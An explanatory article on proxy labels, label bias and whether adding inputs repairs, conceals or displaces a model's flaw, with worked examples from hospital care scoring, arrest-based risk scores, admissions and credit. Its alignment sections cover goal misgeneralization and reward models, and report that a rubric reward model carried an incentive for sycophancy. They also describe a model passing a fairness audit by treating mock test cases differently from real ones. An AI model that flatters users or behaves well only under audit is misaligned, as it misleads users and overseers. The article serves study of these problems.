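# Whether adding data inputs can fix a model's objective or only hides the flaw

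## What are a model's inputs, and what is its objective?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of handwritten rules. Developers collect past cases with an answer for each, and an algorithm searches for a formula that calculates the answer from the details of the case. The resulting program, called a model, then produces answers for new cases. Banks use models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. Chatbots run on much larger models that learned from text.

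People often try to fix a badly behaving model by giving it more data, which can mean more facts about each case, more cases, or some explanation to accompany the cases. This often works. But if the fault lies in what the model learned to predict, extra data can leave the fault in place, hide it from whoever is checking, or shift the harm onto other people. Researchers keep running into this problem in algorithmic fairness, where they mostly study models that score people, and in AI alignment, where they study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

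In an invented example, a parcel company has files on 2,000 warehouse workers. Each file holds the worker's application form, which lists years of experience, score on a sorting test, training college, home address, and whether the person asked for day or night shifts. It also holds a rating from 1 to 5 that a manager gave the worker after the first year. The company wants a model that predicts from a new application how good a worker the applicant would be.

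Each item on the form is a feature, one piece of information about a case that the model receives as input. The rating is the label, the recorded answer that the model is trained to reproduce. Although features and labels sit in the same spreadsheet, labels shape the model only during training, because a new applicant has a form but no rating.

### From what people want to what the model pursues

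The company cares about how well someone will do the job. This is the true target, and no column in the spreadsheet contains it. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers must first turn "good" into a specific, measurable property, and that reasonable people will disagree about which one. The parcel company has chosen managers' ratings. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, illustrate the general situation with almost the same example, in which people want to know job performance but the data contain supervisors' reviews.

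A label that stands in for the true target is a proxy label. Some are quite good. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for programmers, imagines a firm that wants to post helmet coupons to bicycle owners and only knows who recently bought a bicycle. A few of those bicycles were gifts, but the label will do. (A proxy feature is a different thing, in spite of the name. It is an input, such as home address, that carries information about a characteristic the model is not given, such as race.)

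How much harm a proxy label does depends on the kind of error in it. Some of the company's managers are generous and some are strict. If workers are assigned to managers at random, these errors are unrelated to anything on the form and largely cancel over 2,000 workers. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives the exact condition for linear regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are right on average unless the label error is correlated with the features or with the true outcome.

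Now suppose the managers all work days, seldom see the night staff, and rate them half a point below what their work deserves. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the true target. If the managers had rated everybody half a point too low, the ranking of applicants would be unchanged and the company might never need to care. Guerdan and colleagues also discuss a second weakness of the labels. They exist only for people the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

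The next link runs from the label to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. A usual choice is the average squared error,

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²,

where xᵢ stands for the features of worker i, yᵢ for the rating, f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction, and n for the number of workers. The prediction that makes this smallest, for any given set of features, is the average rating of the workers who have those features. Write each rating as true performance plus an error, and the best prediction becomes average performance *plus average error*. Wherever the average error differs between kinds of applicant, the difference goes straight into the model.

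Suppose day and night workers both deserve an average rating of 3.5, but night workers have received an average of 3.0. A model that predicted 3.5 for night applicants would be right about their work, but it would add 0.5², or 0.25, to the average squared error on night workers, so training moves the prediction down to 3.0. Testing the model on ratings held back from training would not expose the problem, because those ratings are also half a point too low for night workers. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other kinds, and this is presumably part of the reason.

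This link can fail even when every rating is fair. The company will hire perhaps 50 of 500 applicants, and it cares about ranking them correctly near the cut-off. But average squared error gives a mistake about an applicant far below the cut-off the same weight as an equally large mistake about a borderline one.

The remaining step is from the training objective to the acquired goal, which is whatever the trained model's behaviour in fact pursues. Suppose the ratings are perfect and the objective is well chosen. So far the company has hired in one town, where nearly all the quick sorters and hardly any of the slow ones went to the same training college. A formula that scores applicants by their sorting test and one that scores them by whether they attended that college do about equally well on the 2,000 files. Then the company opens a depot in a second town, which has its own college, and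 the college formula ranks that town's quickest sorters at the bottom.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two versions of a model can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which version training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts. The danger is greatest out of distribution, on cases unlike those in the training data.

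Shah and colleagues count a model as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The model needs no inner desire and no internal representation of the goal, so even a scoring formula can have one. The college formula qualifies because it is very good at picking graduates of one college. If the second depot had merely recorded the sorting test in the wrong units, the scores there would be nonsense, and the formula's behaviour would not amount to performing any task well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training leads AI systems to aim at, similarly uses "motivation" to mean a description of inputs and outputs that helps predict what a system will do.

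Alignment researchers have names for these failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for an objective that fails to capture what people intended and "goal misgeneralization" for a learned goal that looks correct in training but turns out wrong in use, and notes that one system can have both. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "outer alignment" for closing the gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective, and "inner alignment" for closing the gap between the training objective and the learned system's own. Strictly, the inner problem concerns learned systems that optimise for an objective of their own. "Acquired goal" is a looser term that also covers the college formula.

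### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward models

Suppose the company replaces its formula with a large language model, which takes the whole application as text and writes an assessment. Developers first pre-train such a model on an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that whenever the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. The company could then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This dataset could pair old applications with the assessments that managers wrote about those workers. The labels would then be whole paragraphs, and the objective would still be to reproduce them.

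In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The model is not given an answer to copy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of trial and error it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

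Nobody can write a rule that identifies a good assessment of a job applicant. Developers therefore ask people which of several outputs they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as those people would. That score, which Lambert calls a proxy for human preferences, serves as the reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because optimising too hard for the proxy can produce behaviour that scores well but serves people badly.

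A reward model adds a step between people's judgments and the language model. People's comparisons are labels, and they carry any bias those people have. The reward model learns an imperfect copy of the comparisons, and the language model learns from that copy. If the parcel company's day managers make the comparisons and prefer assessments that are slightly cool about night staff, the language model will learn to write that way, and night staff will lose in wording what they had lost as half a point in the ratings.

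### Four things called "adding data"

A new feature is another column in the spreadsheet, such as each applicant's score on a second test or a reference from an earlier employer. The model then has more information, but it still learns to predict the managers' ratings. If the ratings are biased, an extra feature can even make predictions of the true target worse, as *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows.

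More training examples add rows to the data. Another 20,000 workers rated by the same managers would reduce random error and allow the half-point night-shift penalty to be estimated more precisely. Adding workers from the second town would also break the correlation between sorting speed and college, so a formula that relied on the college would start to lose accuracy in training. The acquired goal can therefore change without anyone changing a rating.

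Added context is text around an example that affects how the model interprets it. During fine-tuning, the company could put a sentence before each old assessment of a night worker, explaining that the manager who wrote it never saw the night shift at work. This sentence is about the example or the request more than the applicant, and developers can change or remove it once the model is in use. The line between context and features is blurred for a language model, which receives everything as text, but the assessment the model must reproduce stays the same. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the two approaches in reinforcement learning: developers can change what training rewards, or they can keep the rewards and change the instructions to ask for the behaviour already being rewarded.

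New labels are also data, but adding them changes what the model is trained to predict. Suppose the company pays outside assessors to watch a sample of workers on both shifts, without telling them the old ratings, and trains the model on the assessors' scores. Those scores replace y in the formula above. For night applicants, predicting 3.5 now minimises the error, and predicting 3.0 gives an error of 0.25. The other three additions (a new feature, more rows from the same managers, or a sentence of context) can change how well the model predicts the old ratings and how it does so, but they leave those ratings as y.

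Data described as "more examples" often includes new labels. If the company adds rows from a depot with fair-minded managers until half of all night workers have fair ratings, the average night rating in the data rises from 3.0 to 3.25, and the model's target becomes a mix of the old ratings and the fair ones. So it matters who supplied the ratings in the new rows. The same applies to fine-tuning a language model on newly written examples of good behaviour, because each example includes an answer for the model to imitate.

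### Repair, concealment and displacement

Suppose the company audits the model with pairs of mock applications that are identical except for the shift, and finds that the night version scores half a point lower. It then tries to fix this by adding data, and one of three things may happen.

A repair makes the model serve the true target better. Training on the outside assessors' scores would be one, provided the assessors judge well.

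A change only conceals the flaw if it improves the measurement and nothing else. For example, the company might add several hundred mock applications to the training data, with equal ratings for both shifts. A flexible model can learn to distinguish the mock applications from real ones, perhaps by their tidy wording, and score them evenly while still marking down real night-shift applicants.

A displacement moves the harm from one group to another. For example, the company might replace the ratings with parcels sorted per hour, converted to the same scale of 1 to 5. Night staff would then be scored fairly. But the warehouse asks workers with teaching experience to train newcomers, and they sort fewer parcels while doing so, so applicants with teaching experience would rank lower.

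With invented figures, and supposing that both groups of real applicants deserve 3.5 on average, the results look like this:

| Data added | Night-shift gap in the audit | Average score, real night applicants | Average score, applicants with teaching experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Outside assessors' scores (repair) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mock applications with equal ratings (concealment) | 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
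| Parcels per hour as the label (displacement) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The audit gives the same result for all three fixes. To tell them apart, the company has to compare the model's scores with a new measure of how well people do the job, one that is independent of the training labels and the audit. If the scores for real night applicants are no closer to that measure than before, the fix was a concealment. To detect a displacement, the company has to make the same comparison for groups who never complained. The new measure will also be a proxy, though hopefully a better one, and such tests are hard to design.

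Checking for a hidden flaw is harder when the concern is a goal the model has acquired. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on AI motivations, stresses that models that behave nearly identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on what drove their behaviour in training. A check for a flaw hidden in this way has to use situations unlike both the training data and the audit.

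A fix can also reduce the overall error while shifting some of it onto other people. If the company has many night workers and few trainers, switching to parcel counts makes the scores more accurate on average but leaves the trainers worse off than before.

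## What does an extra input do when the model predicts the wrong thing?

American hospitals had a real problem much like the parcel company's invented night-shift one. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these products, using a hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

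The software's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but deliberately excluded race. It was meant to estimate a patient's need for care, but it was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

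The model treated Black and white patients about equally well when judged on spending, but not when judged on health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

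Both results can be true because equally sick patients can have different healthcare costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, and lower trust in doctors. The model had correctly learned who would cost less, and they write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

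The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off for admission to the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Same inputs, different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

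| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified both expensive patients and sick ones reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

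Extra information at a later stage did much less. Doctors saw details from the health records of patients the software referred to them, and could have used these to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have made that figure 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

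The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, predictors and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

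This looks like a repair in the sense of the previous section, though its size is uncertain. The measure of success counts chronic conditions, and patients who have trouble reaching a doctor are also less likely to have their conditions diagnosed. Some of the original bias could therefore remain in both the new label and the measure of success.

### Why extra inputs also predict the bias

Write Y for the true target, Y′ for the proxy label, and B for the difference between them, so that Y′ = Y + B. Let X stand for the features, and let E[Y | X] mean the average of Y among people with those features. As with the managers' ratings, the prediction that minimises squared error on the proxy label is

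E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X].

The half-point penalty for night workers was an example of the second term. A new feature can improve the model's estimate of either term. Training cannot separate the two, because the data contain only their sum.

The model's average squared error on the true target also has two parts:

E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[B | X])²].

The model's error on the true target has two parts. The first is the variation in the true target that the features fail to explain, which an extra feature can lower or leave unchanged. The second is the bias that the features allow the model to reproduce, which an extra feature can raise or leave unchanged. The extra feature helps if it lowers the first part by more than it raises the second.

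Suppose every patient needs 10 units of care. Half of them live near good clinics and spend 10. The other half have poor access and spend 7. A model without patients' postcodes predicts the average spending, 8.5, for everyone. Each prediction is 1.5 below the patient's need, so the average squared error on need is 2.25.

Now the developer adds the postcode. The model predicts 10 for the patients with good access and 7 for the rest, which matches everyone's spending exactly. Its squared error on need is zero for the first group and 9 for the second, an average of 4.5. The error on need has doubled, while the error on spending has fallen from 2.25 to zero. A test on held-back spending records would again miss the problem.

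The postcode could still repair the score. If a separate health survey showed that poor access lowers spending by 3, the developer could add 3 to the predictions for the affected postcodes, and everyone would score 10. (In this very tidy population, adding 1.5 to everyone's score without using the postcode would do equally well. If needs varied, the postcode would matter more, since a person who spent 7 last year might need 7 in one area and 10 in the other.)

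The spending records cannot supply that number. They show a gap of 3 between the postcodes, which could reflect poor access, better health, or both. The spending data are the same in every row of the following table.

| Need of patients who spend 7 | Part of the gap due to access | Error on need without postcode | Error on need with postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
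| 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

In the top row, the label is sound and the model was only missing information, so adding 3 to those patients' scores would create an error. Using the postcode becomes harmful once access accounts for more than half of the gap.

### When a model does better with less

Many researchers recommend giving a model every available feature, known as the "kitchen sink" approach. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, summed up the thinking for Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024): "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." The reasoning is that a useful feature will improve the predictions, and training will give a useless one little weight.

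In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Nyarko, Michael Zanger-Tishler and Sharad Goel prove that this reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy. They compare a simple model, which predicts the proxy label from features X, with a complex model that also uses Z. Call the two predictions Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z). The version published in 2024 gives the exact difference between their squared errors on the true target:

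E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X,Z)]} − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)].

If the result is positive, the extra feature makes the model worse. The term in curly brackets is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance at the end measures whether the complex model's predictions rise and fall with the true target among people who share the same X. If that covariance is zero or negative on average, the complex model is never better, and it is worse unless the two models make the same predictions. In the postcode example, the term in brackets is 2.25 and the covariance is zero because everyone has the same need, which gives the increase from 2.25 to 4.5.

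A corollary turns this into a test for a single feature, Z, assuming the complex model's prediction has the form f(X) + cZ, where c is a constant. The developer should leave Z out if its average covariances with the proxy and the true target, given X, have opposite signs. The same holds if its average covariance with the true target is zero and the two models' predictions differ. The 2023 preprint had no exact formula for the difference in error, and it required the covariance condition to hold for every value of X instead of on average.

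A feature always does harm when the signs are opposite, but it can also do harm when they match. In the fourth row of the table above, patients with poor access really do need slightly less care, so the postcode shifts the prediction in the right direction. But it exaggerates the difference so much that the model still does better without it.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Judges in the United States often see a risk score when they decide whether to detain someone who has been arrested. The score is meant to predict future crime, but the label is usually future arrest, which also depends on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite an analysis of speeding that used mobile phone movements to measure how fast people drove. The rate of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after the researchers adjusted for actual speeding.

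Their simplest model has two periods. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are criminal behaviour in the two periods, and A₀ and A₁ are arrests. (B here is behaviour and no longer label bias.) The equations are

B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise,

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise.

α is the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests, β is its effect on behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. δ is the covariance between the two noise terms in behaviour, which makes people who offend more than their neighbours in one period tend to do so in the next. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

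Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is likely to commit fewer crimes in future but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as an input to a model that predicts arrests will therefore raise the score of the person who poses less risk.

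The published supplement to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* shows that the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, is −αγδ when β is zero. It also shows that the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is never negative. With α, γ and δ all at 0.4, as in the paper's simulation, the two covariances are about −0.06 and +0.31.

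The same formulas give a mean squared error on future behaviour of 0.98 for the model that uses only past arrests and 1.14 for the model that also uses neighbourhood. Predicting the average for everybody would give 1.00. In this case, adding neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but its predictions of behaviour go from slightly better than using the average to worse.

As β rises, neighbourhood carries more real information about behaviour. At these settings, the signs stop being opposite when β reaches about 0.09, but the simple model performs better until β reaches about 0.38. A developer who dropped features only when the signs were opposite would keep neighbourhood in many cases where it did harm.

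For a more realistic test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated reoffending by giving each person a probability that depended on age, past arrests and district. They varied the effect of the district from strongly negative to strongly positive.

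The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The simple model did better when the effect of the district was negative, and the complex model did better when the effect was positive enough. The arrests are real, but the researchers chose the effect, so the exercise cannot show whether a real court should use location. It can show a developer how much the answer depends on that assumption.

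### Fewer features in the hospital data

The hospital case allows a firmer test, because the data include later health as well as later spending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used artificial records, released by Obermeyer's team, that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. They trained a complex model with 150 features and a simple model with 128 to predict future medical costs. The simple model's features all described current health and left out past costs and demographic information.

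They then counted how many of each model's highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the simple model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, than the complex model did. Both models had the same faulty label, so the improvement came entirely from the inputs.

The comparison does not separate the effects of the 22 omitted features, which included race, sex, age and past spending. Past spending is the most likely cause of the difference, since a patient with poor access to care this year is likely to have poor access next year.

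Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested a related idea on seven public datasets, covering subjects from income to skin disease. They corrupted the training labels by switching some from favourable to unfavourable for members of a disadvantaged group. They also varied how well the other features revealed group membership, adding a noisy copy of the protected characteristic in some runs and removing the features that best predicted it in others.

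The test data kept their original labels, which may have biases of their own, so the experiments measure only the effect of the bias that the researchers added. Label bias combined with strong proxy features could do far more damage than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group, the problem people blame more often. These results fit the earlier point about adding more rows from the same managers.

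### When more information is still better

This is not a general argument for small models. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* also proves that an extra feature cannot make the ideal model worse on the true target if the label error is independent of the features. E[B | X] is then the same for everyone, so no feature can help predict it. This was the case when the parcel company assigned generous and strict managers at random.

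In practice, a developer needs to know how a feature relates to the true target, such as need or crime, but the data doesn't include that target. The developer can easily calculate the feature's covariance with a proxy such as spending or arrests, but can't calculate its covariance with the true target by collecting more spending or arrest data.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true target for a small sample of people. For example, a few hundred careful health assessments might be too few to train a model but enough to compare two existing models. If even a small sample is impossible, the developer can simulate the true target under a range of plausible assumptions, as the researchers did for crime. They also advise being especially careful with features that have no direct bearing on the risk, because these do little to improve predictions of the true target and may well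 track the bias.

### Modelling the error in the label

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* develops the postcode repair into a general method. Jonas Mikhaeil, Andrew Gelman and Philip Greengard keep the feature that distorts the label and write equations for how it does so. In their model, the true outcome is a hidden quantity that, together with the features, produces the recorded label. The approach is Bayesian, meaning that the researchers first state which values they consider plausible for each unknown number, then use the data to update those beliefs.

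The prior beliefs matter so much in the arrest model because the arrest data can be used to estimate only the sum α + βγ, the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests. They do not show how much of that sum comes from policing and how much from behaviour, just as the spending records could not explain the gap between postcodes. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore supplied narrow ranges for β and γ around the true values, which they knew because the data were simulated. Their model then predicted behaviour better than both the simple and the complex regression at every value of β, and about as well as a regression trained on behaviour itself.

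Neighbourhood is a useful input in this approach. Removing it from the measurement model slightly reduced overall accuracy and made the prediction errors correlate with the level of policing. Supplying the wrong value for β also produced this correlation.

Their second example uses real data on diabetes. The label is whether a person reports a diagnosis, and people without health insurance are more likely to have the disease without knowing it. They cite estimates that 29% of uninsured diabetics in the United States are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured diabetics. The national survey they used also measured blood sugar, so they could check predictions against actual disease.

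Ordinary regressions trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk for everyone. Adding insurance status as a feature made the underestimate worse for uninsured people, because the model learned that they receive fewer diagnoses. The measurement model instead assumed that an uninsured person must be sicker before a doctor diagnoses the disease, and used the 29% and 16% figures to set how much sicker. Its mean squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.014 for both regressions and 0.011 for a model trained on the blood-sugar results.

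The share of correct classifications rose only slightly, from 85.8% to 86.2%, but the predicted risks now closely matched the real ones for both insured and uninsured people. The repair depended on two published percentages that could not have come from the diagnosis records. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable figures exist for crime.

### Choosing features for their meaning

A developer who cannot estimate the bias can try to withhold the information a model would need to reproduce it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application between 4 and 20 points. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between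 0 and 2.5.

Models often receive such documents as embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Embeddings capture a great deal of information, but nobody can say what each number means. Although the researchers left out the gender field, a simple model could recover an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, where guessing would score 50%. After they replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones, the AUC was still 81.3%.

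Isley and colleagues derive a formula for what happens next. It concerns an audit like the parcel company's, with a male and a female version of each application. If the label bias depends only on gender, then

audit gap = gap with true labels + (difference in label bias between men and women) × (how far the two versions differ in their estimated probability of coming from a man).

With the embeddings, the last factor was 0.91 out of 1, so nearly all of the label bias passed into the model. The gap with true labels was −0.64, slightly in women's favour. At the largest bias, which raised men's scores by an average of 5 points relative to women's, the formula gives an audit gap of about 3.9 points. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would admit almost no women, and the admitted class would have lower true scores.

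The researchers instead worked with the admissions staff to build a rubric of 396 things that officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work experience and the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored every application on each item, and the prediction model used those scores instead of the embeddings. Gender was much harder to recover from these scores, with an AUC of 61.7%. The audit gap stayed close to zero at every level of bias, and the selected classes had more women and higher true scores than those the competing methods chose.

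They also trained a kitchen sink model on both the rubric scores and the embeddings. It predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately. The hospital data showed the same pattern, but here the size of the label bias was known.

The test favored the rubric because the researchers built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide and then used the officers' scores as the truth. The rubric therefore contained nearly everything that went into the true target. A separate check gives stronger evidence for the rubric. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true target and added a gender bias to those grades. The rubric model again chose students with higher real grades than the embedding model did.

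It failed on a different kind of bias in another experiment, where Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. Field of study is a legitimate rubric item, so the model could learn to overvalue those subjects. The audit gap remained near zero because changing a name or pronoun does not change a degree. But as the bias grew, the true scores of the admitted class fell, eventually below those of the class the embedding model chose.

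Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward models in *From Constitutions to Control*. They derived 329 criteria from the constitution Anthropic has published for its AI model Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The criteria include whether a response overstates its certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback. A language model scores each response on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of 89 of the scores, with weights that initially come from preference judgments.

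When the preference judgments contained a gender bias, ordinary reward models reproduced most of it, while the rubric-based ones passed much less of it on to the language model. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was more like the favoured degrees. The rubric scores it, and the weights that Gaebler and colleagues estimated from the preference judgments included an incentive for it, so restricting the inputs did not keep this bias out. But because each weight belonged to a named behaviour, they could find the incentive and replace it with a penalty. Language models trained on the corrected reward were much less swayed by users' stated opinions, including on topics absent from the training data.

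## When is a missing input the real fault?

Withholding features helped in these cases because the labels were biased. When the label is sound, there is a simple mathematical argument for adding features instead. Suppose the label is the true target, Y. The best possible prediction from features X has an average squared error of E[Var(Y | X)], the variation in Y that remains among people with the same features. If the predictor also receives a feature Z, then

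E[Var(Y | X,Z)] ≤ E[Var(Y | X)].

The two sides differ by E[Var(E[Y | X,Z] | X)], which measures how much the best prediction changes when Z is added to X. A variance is never negative, so adding Z cannot raise the expected error of an ideal predictor, which need not use Z.

An ideal predictor uses the true average of Y for every combination of features, but a real model must estimate those averages from limited data. Suppose the parcel company's 2,000 ratings are all fair, and it adds a home address that divides the workers evenly among 500 districts. The model now estimates 500 averages from four workers each. If ratings within a district have a variance of 1, each estimate has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.0005 for a single average over all 2,000 workers. The address therefore helps only if the districts' true averages have a variance above about 0.25. With 200,000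 workers, that threshold falls to 0.0025. Practical algorithms reduce this error by pulling the estimates for small districts towards the overall average.

### Why a model makes more errors for one group

The same reasoning can help to explain why a model serves some people worse than others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's expected error for each group a into three parts:

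errorₐ = noiseₐ + biasₐ + varianceₐ.

Noise is the error that even an ideal predictor would make with the available features. Bias is the error from using a type of model that cannot fit the pattern, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. This kind of bias is unrelated to label bias. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different model.

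More examples reduce the variance and a more flexible model can reduce the bias, but only new features reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, a model without further information can make their expected errors equal only by predicting worse than it could for some people.

In one study, researchers trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using a dataset of 32,561 people. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 shrank that gap by 40%. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap between women and men of about 4 percentage points in the share of high earners missed, and about 8 points in the share of low earners wrongly classified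 as high earners.

The researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps between men and women to find where new features might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. The category "manager" may predict men's pay better than women's. If so, a more detailed job title could help.

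In another test, the researchers predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from the notes in their records. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate overall, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the differences. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised every group's error rate, because each model had fewer people to learn from.

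Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside bias in the labels. Their method can show a developer whether to collect data on more people or add more features, but only once the developer has good reason to trust the label.

### Thin credit files

A feature can also be present but unreliable. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that prediction errors can differ between groups even when everyone's features contain the same amount of random error. A model gives less weight to an unreliable feature, which moves its predictions towards the population average. The predictions are then consistently too high or too low for a group whose true average is far from the population's.

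Credit scores are noisier for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the anonymised credit files of 50 million Americans to property records, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan, in the next two years. A widely used credit score predicted these defaults less well for minority applicants, with an AUC 7% lower than for other applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants, the AUC was 9% lower than for the rest.

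To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight barely changed the gap in accuracy. Differences between the files, including past defaults, accounted for about half of it. For example, the commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

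The researchers also added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that often do not appear in ordinary credit files, but the gap did not shrink. Earlier research had found that payday borrowers are often behind on their ordinary debts too, so the existing files may already have contained most of the useful information in the new records.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated how much the noise matters for lending. In their model, a lender combines each applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group. With the score as the only information, the lender's estimate of creditworthiness is

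(h × score + h₀ × group average) / (h + h₀).

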